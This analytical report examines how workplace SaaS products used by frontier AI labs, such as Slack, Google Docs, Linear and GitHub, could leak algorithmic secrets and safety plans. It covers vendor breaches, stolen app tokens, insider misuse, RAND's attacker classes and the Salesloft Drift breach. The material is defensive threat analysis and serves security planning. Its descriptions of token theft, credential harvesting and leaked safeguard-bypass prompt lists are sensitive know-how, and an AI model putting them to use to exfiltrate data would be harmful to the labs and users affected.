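# Third-party productivity software as a leak path for the secrets of frontier AI labs

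## What AI labs keep in outside software and who can reach it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Like staff at other technology companies, their employees talk in chat channels, draft plans in shared documents, track work as tickets and keep code in shared repositories. Other companies run much of the software they use for this. In this arrangement, usually called software as a service (SaaS), a vendor runs a program on its own or rented servers, and customers use it over the internet. Examples include Slack (chat), Google Workspace (documents and email), Linear and Asana (tickets) and GitHub (code).

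A lab's use of SaaS products matters for AI security because researchers write down unpublished methods and plans in their everyday work. Text they enter in a SaaS product is stored on computers that the lab does not control.

### How a vendor holds a customer's data

When a company signs up, the vendor creates a workspace for it with its own users, channels and files. Software usually keeps these workspaces separate. Many customers' messages may be stored in the same databases on the same machines, and the vendor's program checks which customer is making each request.

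Some of the customer's employees are administrators, who can add and remove accounts, approve outside apps, set how long messages are kept and decide whether staff may share documents by public link. On many business plans they can also export messages in bulk, including private ones, for use in legal disputes. An intruder with an administrator's account can therefore reach far more than one with an ordinary employee's.

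Most workspaces also have connected apps, which are other products with permission to read or write data there. An employee or administrator approves a list of permissions, and the workspace vendor issues an access token, a long string of characters that the app presents with every request. The company behind the app stores the token on its own servers. Anyone who obtains it can usually make the same requests as the app without a password or second login step, because the access has already been approved. A token's permissions may be narrow or cover everything the approving employee can see, and it may expire within hours or last until somebody revokes it.

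Slack's directory page for the Claude app lists what a customer lets the app view and do. By default, the app's operator keeps conversations until the customer decides otherwise. A single app can also reach several products. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* uses the app to investigate internal bugs, with access to Linear, GitHub and the monitoring service Datadog.

The vendor's own staff may also be able to read a customer's data. Engineers keep the databases running, and support staff sometimes need to look inside a customer's workspace to find a fault. Vendors commonly restrict this access with approvals and logs, though practice varies by product. The vendor also has subcontractors, such as the company whose servers it rents and perhaps an outside help desk or a supplier of AI models for search and summaries. Some of them hold customer data or can reach it, and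 the customer usually has no contract with them.

Encryption usually doesn't stop the vendor, or an attacker inside the vendor's service, from reading a lab's data. Encryption in transit protects data from someone tapping the network between an employee's laptop and the vendor's servers, and encryption at rest protects it from someone who steals the vendor's disks. But the vendor ordinarily holds the key, because its servers must decrypt the text to display a channel, search for a word or summarize a thread. An attacker who gets into the running service with a stolen token or a vendor engineer's login therefore receives decrypted text. End-to-end encryption, in which only the participants' devices hold keys, would prevent the vendor from reading the data, but it would also disable search and AI summaries on the vendor's servers. Some vendors let the customer hold the master key, in which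 case part of this does not apply. Slack's undated customer story about OpenAI lists data encryption among the features of the Enterprise Grid plan, but that phrase alone does not establish whether Slack can read the messages.

### Which services the labs use

Public knowledge of the labs' tools comes mostly from job advertisements, employees' accounts and customer stories that vendors publish as marketing. Vendors have an incentive to exaggerate how much a lab relies on their product, and a job advertisement may name a product only because experience with it would be useful. The evidence that a lab uses a product is good when different kinds of source agree.

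The sources agree most closely on OpenAI's use of Slack. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI for about a year from May 2024, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that "everything, and I mean everything, runs on Slack." He remembered receiving about ten emails while he was there. He also described the company as secretive, with a handful of Slack workspaces that each had their own permissions. According to a Slack customer story written some time after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI had been a customer since 2018 and had more than 170 channels on Slack Connect, a feature that joins a channel to another company's workspace.

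The best source on documents is *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, January 2026), an engineering post about an AI agent that answers employees' questions about company data. The agent reads Slack, Google Docs and the document service Notion, where OpenAI's staff record launches, reliability incidents and internal codenames. OpenAI switched to Linear for tickets in November 2023, and more than 2,000 people there came to use it, according to Linear's undated customer story *Moving fast and tackling complexity*.

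It is less clear where OpenAI hosts its code. French-Owen described one giant repository and a company that ran everything on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but did not name the service that holds the repository. OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Software Engineer, Agent Productivity* mentions GitHub only in a list of platforms where experience would be a bonus. None of these sources identifies a transcription service for OpenAI's meetings.

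Anthropic has been more explicit. Anthropic's *IT Systems Engineer*, an undated and now closed job advertisement, lists the core applications that the new hire would administer: Google Workspace, Slack, Asana, the document tool Outline, "GitHub/Gitlab", and Jira with the rest of the Atlassian suite. A newer posting from March 2026, Anthropic's *IT Systems Engineer, Enterprise SaaS* (2026), describes Google Workspace and Slack as platforms that every employee uses every day. Alex Albert, who led developer relations at Anthropic, told the workplace publication Charter, apparently in 2025, that he transcribed all his Google Meet calls and that the transcripts went automatically into his Google Drive.

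Slack's *Scaling Smarter*, another undated customer story, lists research and engineering among the Anthropic teams that use Slack, along with sales and product. An Anthropic speaker at Salesforce's 2025 conference called Slack the company's "central nervous system".

Meta used Google's products for years. Gazetteer, a San Francisco news outlet, reported, citing a staff member, that Google Chat had become Meta's main internal chat service and that the company had also adopted NotebookLM Pro, Google's AI research assistant. Meta has since decided to move its chat to Slack. *Meta is dropping Google Chat for Slack* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, explained the move in a memo, saying Slack was the strongest platform for AI agents.

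Google DeepMind differs from the other labs because its parent company makes Google Workspace. To the extent that DeepMind's researchers work in Google's own products, they are not using an outside vendor. The material above does not cover xAI, whose practices may differ from those of the other labs.

Several of these vendors compete with or invest in the labs that use their software. Google stores documents for both OpenAI and Anthropic, competes with both, and is an investor in Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) cites Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout as one reason Anthropic's lead might not last. Salesforce, which owns Slack, holds a stake of roughly $5 billion in Anthropic according to Rework, a business software site that is not a strong source for the figure. Slack's AI features use Claude, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's daily conversations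 therefore run through Slack, whose owner profits if OpenAI's main rival does well. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, owns GitHub, which Anthropic has listed among its core applications.

These ties are not evidence that any vendor has read a rival's data. A vendor caught doing so would lose customers well beyond the AI industry. That risk strongly deters companies from reading rivals' data as a matter of policy, but it is a weaker deterrent to a single employee with database access.

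### Agents as readers

In 2026, AI agents work inside Slack workspaces as connected apps, which was uncommon in 2022, and they are most useful when they can read a lot. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) explains that the company's agents get their knowledge from searchable text in Slack, code, documents and meeting notes, so Anthropic opens new channels to the whole company by default. It draws a small number of security boundaries, each around an entire Slack workspace, document library or set of transcripts, and lets information flow freely inside each one. Anthropic does this because item-by-item sharing confuses both staff and agents. However, one compromised account or app inside a boundary can read more than it could if items were shared individually.

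*How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to read every Slack channel on incidents, escalations, support and product feedback and to report a week's worth of customers' problems. Claude condensed some 120 raw findings into a write-up in about 50 minutes, a job she estimated would have taken her at least a week. An intruder with the same permissions could presumably search the channels about as fast.

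Both labs employ people to control this. The duties in Anthropic's March 2026 opening, in the fuller text that the job site Teal reposted, include governing third-party apps and designing compartments for data. The agent engineer OpenAI sought would manage permissions, replace credentials regularly and retire old integrations. Another OpenAI posting, *IT Software Architect, SaaS Enablement and Governance*, describes a team that tries to reduce "software sprawl". These postings are evidence that the labs are paying attention to the problem, but they don't show how well the controls work.

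### Algorithmic secrets, safety-relevant plans and model weights

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The definition comes from the research organization RAND, where Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the term "algorithmic insight" and include the practical implementation as well as the idea. They sort insights by the stage at which they apply:

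- Before and during training, an insight might be a new model architecture or a better way to clean data at scale.
- After the main training, it might be a method like reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's judgments of its answers.
- Once the model is in use, it might be a trick that makes the model cheaper to run, or supporting software that draws better answers from it.

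Raw datasets fall outside the definition, and so does general knowledge that is already public.

A safety-relevant plan is unpublished material on how a lab will handle danger, covering evaluation results, known gaps in safeguards, incident plans and decisions about release. One example is a list of prompts that still get past a model's filter on weapons questions, with the date by which engineers expect to fix the filter. Others are an unreleased test result on a model's hacking ability, or a memo on which findings would delay a launch. The harm from a leak varies widely. The list of prompts would help a malicious user the same day, whereas the test result might embarrass the lab and inform the public.

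Some documents belong in both categories. RLHF, for example, made models both safer and far more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it to show that early theft would have given the thief an advantage in every later model they trained, though not a working model.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief with enough hardware can run the model at once. An algorithmic secret is useful only to someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, or who can sell it to someone who does. For workplace software, the difference in size matters more. A frontier model's weights are enormous files that a lab can keep on a few guarded servers and that nobody pastes into a chat message, while an insight may fit in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.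 They give the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, as an example of an idea that is both important and compact.

It is uncertain how many such ideas are in the labs' Slack channels and Google documents. Xu and colleagues mention launches, incidents and codenames, none of which is a training method. The separate workspaces that French-Owen mentions suggest that OpenAI keeps some material apart. But many techniques are useless until engineers outside the original team can apply them, and those engineers have to read about them somewhere. An outsider can safely infer that ordinary research discussion takes place in these tools, but can only guess whether the most valuable recipes are there as well.

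### How one idea becomes five copies

The lab and the idea in the following example are invented, but the sources above connect the products with OpenAI or Anthropic.

A researcher posts in a Slack channel that a small model needed a fifth less computing power when the hardest mathematics problems came late in training. Colleagues ask questions, and she writes a design document in Google Docs with the exact schedule and a chart. Her manager opens a Linear ticket to try the schedule on a larger model. An engineer commits the code to GitHub with a one-line explanation. The team reviews the results on Google Meet, which saves a transcript to Google Drive.

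| Copy | Likely readers at the lab | Connected apps that may read it | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack thread | Members of the channel, or the whole workspace if the channel is open; administrators with export rights | AI assistant, ticket bot | Slack (Salesforce) |
| Design document | People on the sharing list, or every employee with the link; administrators | AI assistant, company search index | Google |
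| Ticket | The project team, often all of engineering; administrators | Slack bot that posts updates, coding agent | Linear |
| Code commit | Everyone with read access to the repository; its owners | Automated testing service, coding agent | GitHub (Microsoft) |
| Meeting transcript | The organizer, and invitees who receive a copy; administrators | AI assistant, note-taking app | Google |

In every row, the vendor's authorized staff and some of its subcontractors may be able to reach the text too.

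The design document contains the whole method and the ticket perhaps one sentence, but one sentence may be enough to reveal an idea this simple. The idea is therefore only as well protected as its most widely accessible copy. If two thousand people can read the Slack channel, the researcher gains little by restricting her document to six.

Todorova describes a similar but harmless case. An employee asked Claude to find every sales representative who had requested a certain feature. Claude had no direct access to the hub where the company collects product feedback, so it found the hub's items through mentions of them in Slack. Claude read only what it had permission to read, so no control failed. The restriction on the hub did not cover what people had written about the hub elsewhere.

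Software also makes copies that no employee intends. OpenAI's data agent relies on a pipeline that takes in documents from Slack, Google Docs and Notion, converts them into numerical form for search, and stores the result with the original permissions. Xu and colleagues write that a separate service checks those permissions whenever somebody asks a question. The check protects against colleagues who look for documents they aren't allowed to read, but the text is still stored in one more place. Engineers' laptops also hold full copies of the repository, and further copies exist in notification emails and the vendors' backups, so deleting the first Slack thread would achieve little.

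### Five access paths

An outsider can get at these copies in five ways. Real incidents sometimes combine two of them.

1. Breach of the vendor. An attacker breaks into the vendor's systems, or into those of a subcontractor that holds customer data, and copies what is there. One intrusion can expose many customers at once. The lab may have made no mistake at all, and it may learn of the theft only when the vendor does.

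2. Theft through a connected app. The attacker steals an access token, typically from the company behind the app, and requests data just as the app would. Nobody has to break into Slack or Google for this, and the requests can pass for normal traffic. In the example, the ticket bot's token might be enough to read the original thread.

3. Compromise or misconfiguration on the customer's side. An attacker tricks an employee out of a password or copies a login session from a laptop. Or nobody attacks anything, and an employee sets the design document to open for anyone with the link, or posts the idea in a channel that the lab shares with a customer. (A researcher who leaks on purpose is a different problem, since that person would have access wherever the software ran.)

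4. Misuse by vendor staff. A support agent or engineer at the vendor uses legitimate access to read or copy a customer's data, out of curiosity, for money or on behalf of a government. Encryption at rest is no obstacle if the person works through systems that decrypt the text.

5. Compelled disclosure. A court or government agency orders the vendor to hand over a customer's data, and in some cases forbids it to tell the customer. A vendor that holds the keys can comply without the lab's help, so the lab may have no chance to object.

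## What threat models and estimates say

Outsiders will work harder to use one of these paths if the text it exposes is worth more. Researchers have estimated the value of algorithmic secrets in terms of computing power, and security experts have judged how a thief would try to get them. Both rely more on assumptions and professional opinion than on observed thefts. A lab that has lost a secret may not know it, and has little reason to announce it.

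### What a lead is worth

The common way to value an algorithmic secret is by the computing power it saves. A method that reaches the same performance with half the computation is worth about as much to its owner as twice the hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that such methods together produce roughly a threefold gain every year, relying on a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* covers models from 2012 to 2023 and reports that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^1.5).

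The rate of algorithmic progress may have risen since. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates it at about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Researchers who overestimate a model's compute will credit hardware with gains that came from better methods, so the published yearly rates could be too low. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

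A yearly rate gives the value of a lead. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, then *m* months of progress are worth *g* to the power of *m*/12. For a lead of six months, that is the square root of the yearly rate:

- about 1.7 at threefold a year
- about 2.4 at sixfold a year

Suppose a rival is six months behind and plans a training run that needs $1 billion of computing. If it stole and could use every improvement from those six months, the same result would cost about $580 million at the slower rate of improvement and $410 million at the faster one.

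That is the value of everything the lab learned in half a year, and one Slack thread contains only part of that knowledge. The hypothetical researcher in the earlier example cut the computing power needed by a fifth, which is a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency. If such gains multiply, a lab needs about five a year to improve threefold and about eight to improve sixfold. So a single leaked idea can matter, but a thief who wants the lab's whole lead has to keep collecting ideas or take a large archive at once.

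Data from 2026 give another reason to treat these rates with caution. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how poorly each model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Larger training runs and better methods both lower log-perplexity, so these figures do not give a new rate of progress for algorithms. But they suggest that an average from 2012 to 2023 is a weak guide to the present. If better methods account for much of the acceleration, six months of secrets may now be worth more than a factor of 2.4.

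### Why a thief may gain less

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the period in which a secret gives an advantage its shelf life. It ends when a better method replaces the secret or somebody else finds it. They write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Recent text in workplace software is therefore much more valuable than old text. A rival that is six months behind and steals an archive ending six months ago will already know many of the things in it.

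Records of failed experiments lose value more slowly than other content in old archives. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded the discussions at their workshop, they counted knowledge of what does not work as part of an algorithmic insight. A failed experiment seldom survives in the final code, but the chat thread about it usually does, and a rival who obtained the thread could skip the experiment.

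Rivals also make their own discoveries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. They credit algorithmic innovation with part of that success and do not allege theft. Even a supposedly cheap competitor needs a lot of hardware, however. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for its final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments, but outside analysts estimated its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

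A thief without the hardware for large training runs may get little from a method that pays off only at that scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. According to research Davidson discusses, many real innovations follow this pattern, and some reduce efficiency at small scale.

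The thief may also need data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The ratio could be quite different at a frontier lab, because their largest runs used 10^19 operations, at least a million times fewer than a frontier model's, and they scored the models on fairly easy questions. But if the ratio holds roughly, a stolen model design is worth less than a stolen method for cleaning and selecting data. A one-page document can describe such a method, though the thief would still have to gather the raw text and do the cleaning.

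Together these objections imply that only rival labs, and states that have or support a lab, could use a typical stolen training secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make an exception for techniques applied after the main training or while a model is running. These are cheap enough that a small team, or even one person, could use them to improve a publicly available model.

### RAND's study of attackers and defenses

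The July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is the most detailed public study of how thieves might get algorithmic secrets. It relies mainly on the judgment of 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025 and ten of whom completed written worksheets. Four had a background in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in hardware security and three in human intelligence (getting secrets from people). Only one listed expertise in supply-chain attacks, one in AI research and one in AI safety. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, read published work on past thefts, and later asked for comments from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

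Experts rated a list of attack vectors, which are particular techniques for getting at a secret. They answered yes or no on whether each vector was feasible for each of five classes of attacker, and whether defenses could reduce the danger. The researchers added up the answers, converted the totals to a scale of one to five, and compared the attackers' scores with those of the defenses. Where the scores differed widely, the researchers strengthened or weakened the proposed defenses.

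A score from this method mostly measures agreement among the experts. A five means that nearly all of them thought an attack feasible, but the attack may still be rare or unlikely to succeed. The published study describes the results in words without giving individual scores, so readers cannot see how an attack on a vendor ranked against, say, a bribe.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines the attacker classes, called operational capacities (OC). Each has a matching insight security level (ISL), a set of protections meant to stop attackers in that class.

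| Attacker class | Size of the operation | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Matching level, with examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | ISL1: basic protections, such as intrusion detection on networks and laptops |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers going after easy targets | ISL2: encrypted disks, centrally managed devices, access by role, exit procedures for leavers |
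| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or one insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | ISL3: sensitivity labels on documents, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with a state's resources | $10 million | Routine operations of leading intelligence agencies | ISL4: key systems cut off from the internet, no outside AI coding assistants, travel rules |
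| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with a state's resources | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | ISL5: isolated facilities, staff with security clearance, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Each level includes everything below it, and all of them assume that the lab already protects its model weights to a suitable standard. From ISL2 upward, the levels also separate teams' information increasingly strictly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect each of the first four levels to "likely" stop the attackers it is matched to. For ISL5, they write only that one could plausibly claim it would stop most of the attackers at that level. They don't recommend a level to any lab, since the choice depends on what the secret is worth and who wants it.

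RAND's security levels do not specifically allow or forbid Slack or Google Docs, but they have fairly clear consequences for such products. ISL2 forbids staff to send sensitive material through personal email or unmanaged messaging apps, which leaves room for a Slack workspace that the lab administers. Employees in the study's illustration of ISL1 use a platform of this kind. Such a workspace is harder to reconcile with ISL4, under which the systems that run the most sensitive work have no internet connection. At ISL5 the best-protected secrets never leave isolated networks, which rules out discussing them on a vendor's chat service. A lab that discusses its most valuable methods in ordinary SaaS products might therefore meet RAND's standard for protection against criminal groups, but not its standard for protection against a determined major power.

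### Vendors among the 44 attack vectors

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories, from stolen passwords to military takeover of a building. Thirty-eight come from the earlier report on model weights and six are new. Four of the 44 are supply-chain attacks, and two of those directly concern workplace software.

The study calls the first "services and equipment the organization uses". It covers chat and workspace software, code repositories, operating systems and chips. The attacker tampers with a product that the customer then installs or relies on. One of the study's examples is the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders got into customers' systems by hiding malicious code in updates to network-management software. Another is Crypto AG, an encryption-machine seller that American and German intelligence secretly owned.

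The second is "vendors with access to information", where the attacker targets a company that already holds the customer's data or has a login to the customer's systems. For example, thieves used credentials stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records. The study names Slack, GitHub and Notion as such vendors, along with cloud providers and security tools that can read a lab's code.

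An intruder who arrives through a tampered product has to act inside the lab's systems, where its security team may notice. If the vendor already holds the data, the whole theft can take place on machines the lab doesn't monitor.

Most of the five access paths appear in RAND's list. Breach of the vendor and misuse by vendor staff both fall under the entry for vendors with access to information. Theft through a connected app fits two entries, because the app's maker is a vendor and the app's access token is a credential. Compromise or misconfiguration on the customer's side appears as several vectors, including social engineering (tricking employees), exposed credentials, configuration errors and poorly guarded extra copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention, under extra copies, that research documentation accumulates in Google Docs, Notion and Confluence.

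The study has no separate entry for compelled disclosure. The nearest is "organizational leverage", in which an adversary gains a financial or legal hold over a company and uses it to force access. The study also assumes that state attackers have legal cover, but its experts' ratings do not cover how easily a government could order a vendor to hand over a workspace.

On the customer's side, the experts rated attacks through exposed credentials, misconfiguration and social engineering as feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes. In an example from the study, an employee of an imaginary lab pastes a full training recipe, worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, into a Slack channel that dozens of people can see. An attacker who gets into any one of their accounts can then steal the recipe, even if Slack's own security is perfect.

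The experts also gave high scores to software supply-chain attacks at every level of attacker. The examples behind these scores are mostly poisoned open-source components, which developers download and build into their own programs, so the scores are weak evidence about SaaS vendors. Breaking into Slack or Google is a different task, and probably much harder for an amateur.

### The case that people are the bigger leak

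Experts at the workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat, which counts against treating software as the main way secrets get out. Human intelligence includes bribery, blackmail, seduction, planting a spy among job applicants, and steering a friendly conversation toward useful information. Employees can also give secrets away even when no spy is involved, in a conference talk or over drinks. None of the six vectors that the researchers added for algorithmic secrets concerns a vendor, and five involve former employees, casual conversation, or somebody watching or listening to people at work.

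The make-up of the group does not explain the result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report overwhelming agreement that insiders and human sources are primary risks, though only three of the 20 listed human intelligence as an area of expertise. Vendors may have had too few advocates, since only one of the 20 was a supply-chain specialist, but that specialist would have had to persuade many of the others.

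If a rival can hire the researcher or hear the idea at a party, moving a lab's chat to a safer server still leaves the rival an easier way to get it. This argument is strongest for ideas simple enough to remember. An engineer who remembers that hard problems should come late in training is much less likely to remember the exact schedule, the settings of 40 failed runs and the chart that persuaded her manager. A copy of the workspace contains all of this exactly as written, along with work by people the thief has never met.

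The two routes also overlap. A bribed employee may search Slack for a week and export what turns up. RAND's list would count that as a human source, but how much he could take would depend on what he could reach in the workspace. A stolen archive also shows who works on what and who is unhappy, which would help a spy choose whom to approach. Workplace software therefore still matters, even though the finding means that a lab could fix every weakness at its vendors and still lose its best ideas to a well-funded state.

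### The AI 2027 forecast and Aschenbrenner's essay

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to put numbers on theft. Dean (2025) had tried a year earlier, in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might develop through the end of 2027. The forecast uses the same five attacker classes as RAND. Dean imagines ranking everything a lab wrote in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes. He considers a lab secure against a class of attacker if, with 95 percent probability, the attacker gets no more than one kilobyte of that.

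One kilobyte is about 160 words of English, or one long Slack message. Dean compares that kilobyte with two terabytes for a model's weights and calls the difference about a millionfold, though his figures give a factor of two billion. Either way, limiting the traffic out of a lab's data centers slows the theft of weights but does not protect the lab's secrets.

Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading American lab had fairly broad access to its secrets, rising to around 2,000 through 2026. He assumed that a foreign power had compromised about 0.5 percent of them at first, or about five people, and 1 percent at the peak in 2026, or about 20. He based the initial rate roughly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. He thought that even an amateur might get something important by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000 or sending a well-targeted phishing message.

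Dean mentions Slack once in the forecast, as an example of a route that needs no insider, but does not estimate how often that route would work. Most of his numbers are about people, a focus he shares with RAND's experts. Anonymous polls of security professionals informed some of the forecast, but the questions he reports cover stolen weights, spies and the difficulty of reaching the highest security level, not workplace software.

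The claim that the SaaS products labs use are a serious weakness goes back at least to 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the labs kept things on "easily hackable SaaS services". He listed this alongside gossip at parties, screens visible through office windows and the lack of background checks, and gave no incident or test to support the claim.

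His larger argument was that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. He assumed that methods improve by a factor of about 3.2 a year and that American labs would be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. At that rate, a factor of 10 takes two years and a factor of 100 takes four. Dean, writing in 2025, put the American lead at about six months, which gives a factor of 1.8. Their rates of progress hardly differ from the RAND figure, so nearly all of the difference between 1.8 and 100 comes from how long a lead they expected.

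Aschenbrenner's second argument can't be expressed in multiples of compute. He expected progress to stall when labs ran out of useful text to train on, and thought that whoever solved this, perhaps with reinforcement learning or artificial data, would have something that no amount of hardware could replace. That could be true of some secrets, but it is less persuasive when the product itself reveals the idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as an example of a concept that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A workspace might contain the details of how to train them, which are better hidden.

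He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but the prediction is hard to check because a successful theft leaves little public trace, and a Chinese lab that catches up may have made the breakthroughs itself.

Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security slows research by arguing that a national lead at 90 percent speed is better than no lead. The arithmetic supports him if theft is the alternative. If progress is threefold a year, a lab that works 10 percent more slowly loses a factor of about 1.1 over a year, while a thief with six months of its secrets gains 1.7. But the lab's loss is certain, and its domestic competitors may not slow down at all. He called this a tragedy of the commons. It is a good reason to expect labs to spend less on security than would be best for everyone, but it does not show whether they should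 spend the money on securing chat software or on vetting staff.

### What expert judgment cannot establish

Experts can identify routes that a defender has overlooked and recognize when a defense is clearly too weak to stop an attacker, but they are poorly placed to estimate how often anyone uses a route. An attack that all 20 of RAND's participants considered feasible may never have happened to an AI lab. Estimating what share of lost secrets went through vendors would require a representative sample of thefts, including undetected ones.

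In RAND's study, some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio leaks were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought they were essential for defending against states. Neither group had a record of thefts from AI labs that would show which view was right.

These works are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Aschenbrenner recommended RAND's 2024 report on weights as the best public guide, and Dean took his attacker classes from it. The 2026 study extends the RAND report, shares two authors with it, and cites Dean's forecast.

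The experts held their workshop in May 2025, before AI agents became common in labs' Slack workspaces. Some participants were already concerned that AI assistants might show employees material they weren't authorized to see. A group that met today would probably pay more attention to connected apps, though nobody has repeated the workshop.

### What a leaked safety-relevant plan is worth, and to whom

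None of the estimates above applies to safety-relevant plans. A plan for handling danger does not reduce the computing power needed for training, so its value cannot be measured in computing power and depends instead on who gets it. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight also excludes most such plans.

People who want to misuse a model can use a leaked list of prompts that get past its safeguards without a data center or engineers. The list could help thousands of people at once, but only until the lab closes the gaps. A leaked training secret, by contrast, helps a few well-equipped organizations for months or years. Detecting the leak quickly therefore matters more for the prompt list. A lab that learns of the leak the same day can block the worst prompts or restrict the model, but it has no way to take back a training method that a rival has learned.

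Incident plans would interest a narrower group. An intruder who knows which alarms the security team watches, and what it will shut down first, can plan around both. If test questions leak and later models train on them, good scores no longer show that a model is safe.

Rivals would care more about release decisions. A lab that learns a competitor will launch in six weeks may cut its own testing short to launch first. Such information could become more sensitive if labs agree to pace their work. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use shared measurements to set common safety standards, and Kaplan describes the idea as limits that labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under such an agreement, an internal memo about crossing a limit early would be valuable to every other participant and to governments.

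Publishing some material does more good than keeping it secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's internal log-perplexity figures because he judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed giving competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and noted that labs rarely share such data. Disclosing a test result that shows a model to be dangerous may also do more good than withholding it. RAND's ISL2 protections include safe ways for staff to report concerns, which give employees an alternative to leaking.

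Theft of algorithmic secrets can also reduce safety by shortening a lab's lead. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very capable systems safe, and that a lead of one or two months would leave none. A longer lead helps safety only if the lab is willing to slow down when it needs to. If the lab would use the whole lead to build a stronger model sooner, theft still helps a competitor but removes little time for safety work.

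## Breaches of workplace software: cases and counts

RAND's experts lacked a record of real thefts. Breach reports supply part of it, because a company that loses its customers' data usually has to tell them how it happened. Few of the companies below build AI models, but they use the same kinds of software as the labs, and in several cases the same products. The affected companies wrote many of these reports themselves. Their admissions are more reliable than their denials, because they have good reason to play down the damage and little reason to invent embarrassing details.

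### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells Drift, a chat agent for company websites. Customers commonly connect it to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support tickets, so Drift's systems held access tokens for the connected customers. In August 2025 an intruder used those tokens to copy data from the customers' Salesforce accounts.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's investigation of the theft. From August 8 until at least August 18, the intruder sent Salesforce ordinary database queries through the approved app. Some queries only counted the records of each type, while others listed a customer's active users or fetched up to 10,000 support tickets at a time. The intruder then searched the copied data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and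 colleagues judged that collecting such credentials was the main aim.

Support tickets are a good place to look for credentials, since people paste logs and keys into them when something breaks. Cloudflare, a network company and one of the victims, reported in September 2025 that it had found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on August 20, twelve days after the first known query. On August 28 Google widened its warning, saying the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, a figure that may include some whose data the intruder never copied.

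The twelve days also understate how long the intruder went unnoticed. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, later found that the intruder had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. From there the intruder got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. The intruder therefore first got in about five months before Salesloft shut them out.

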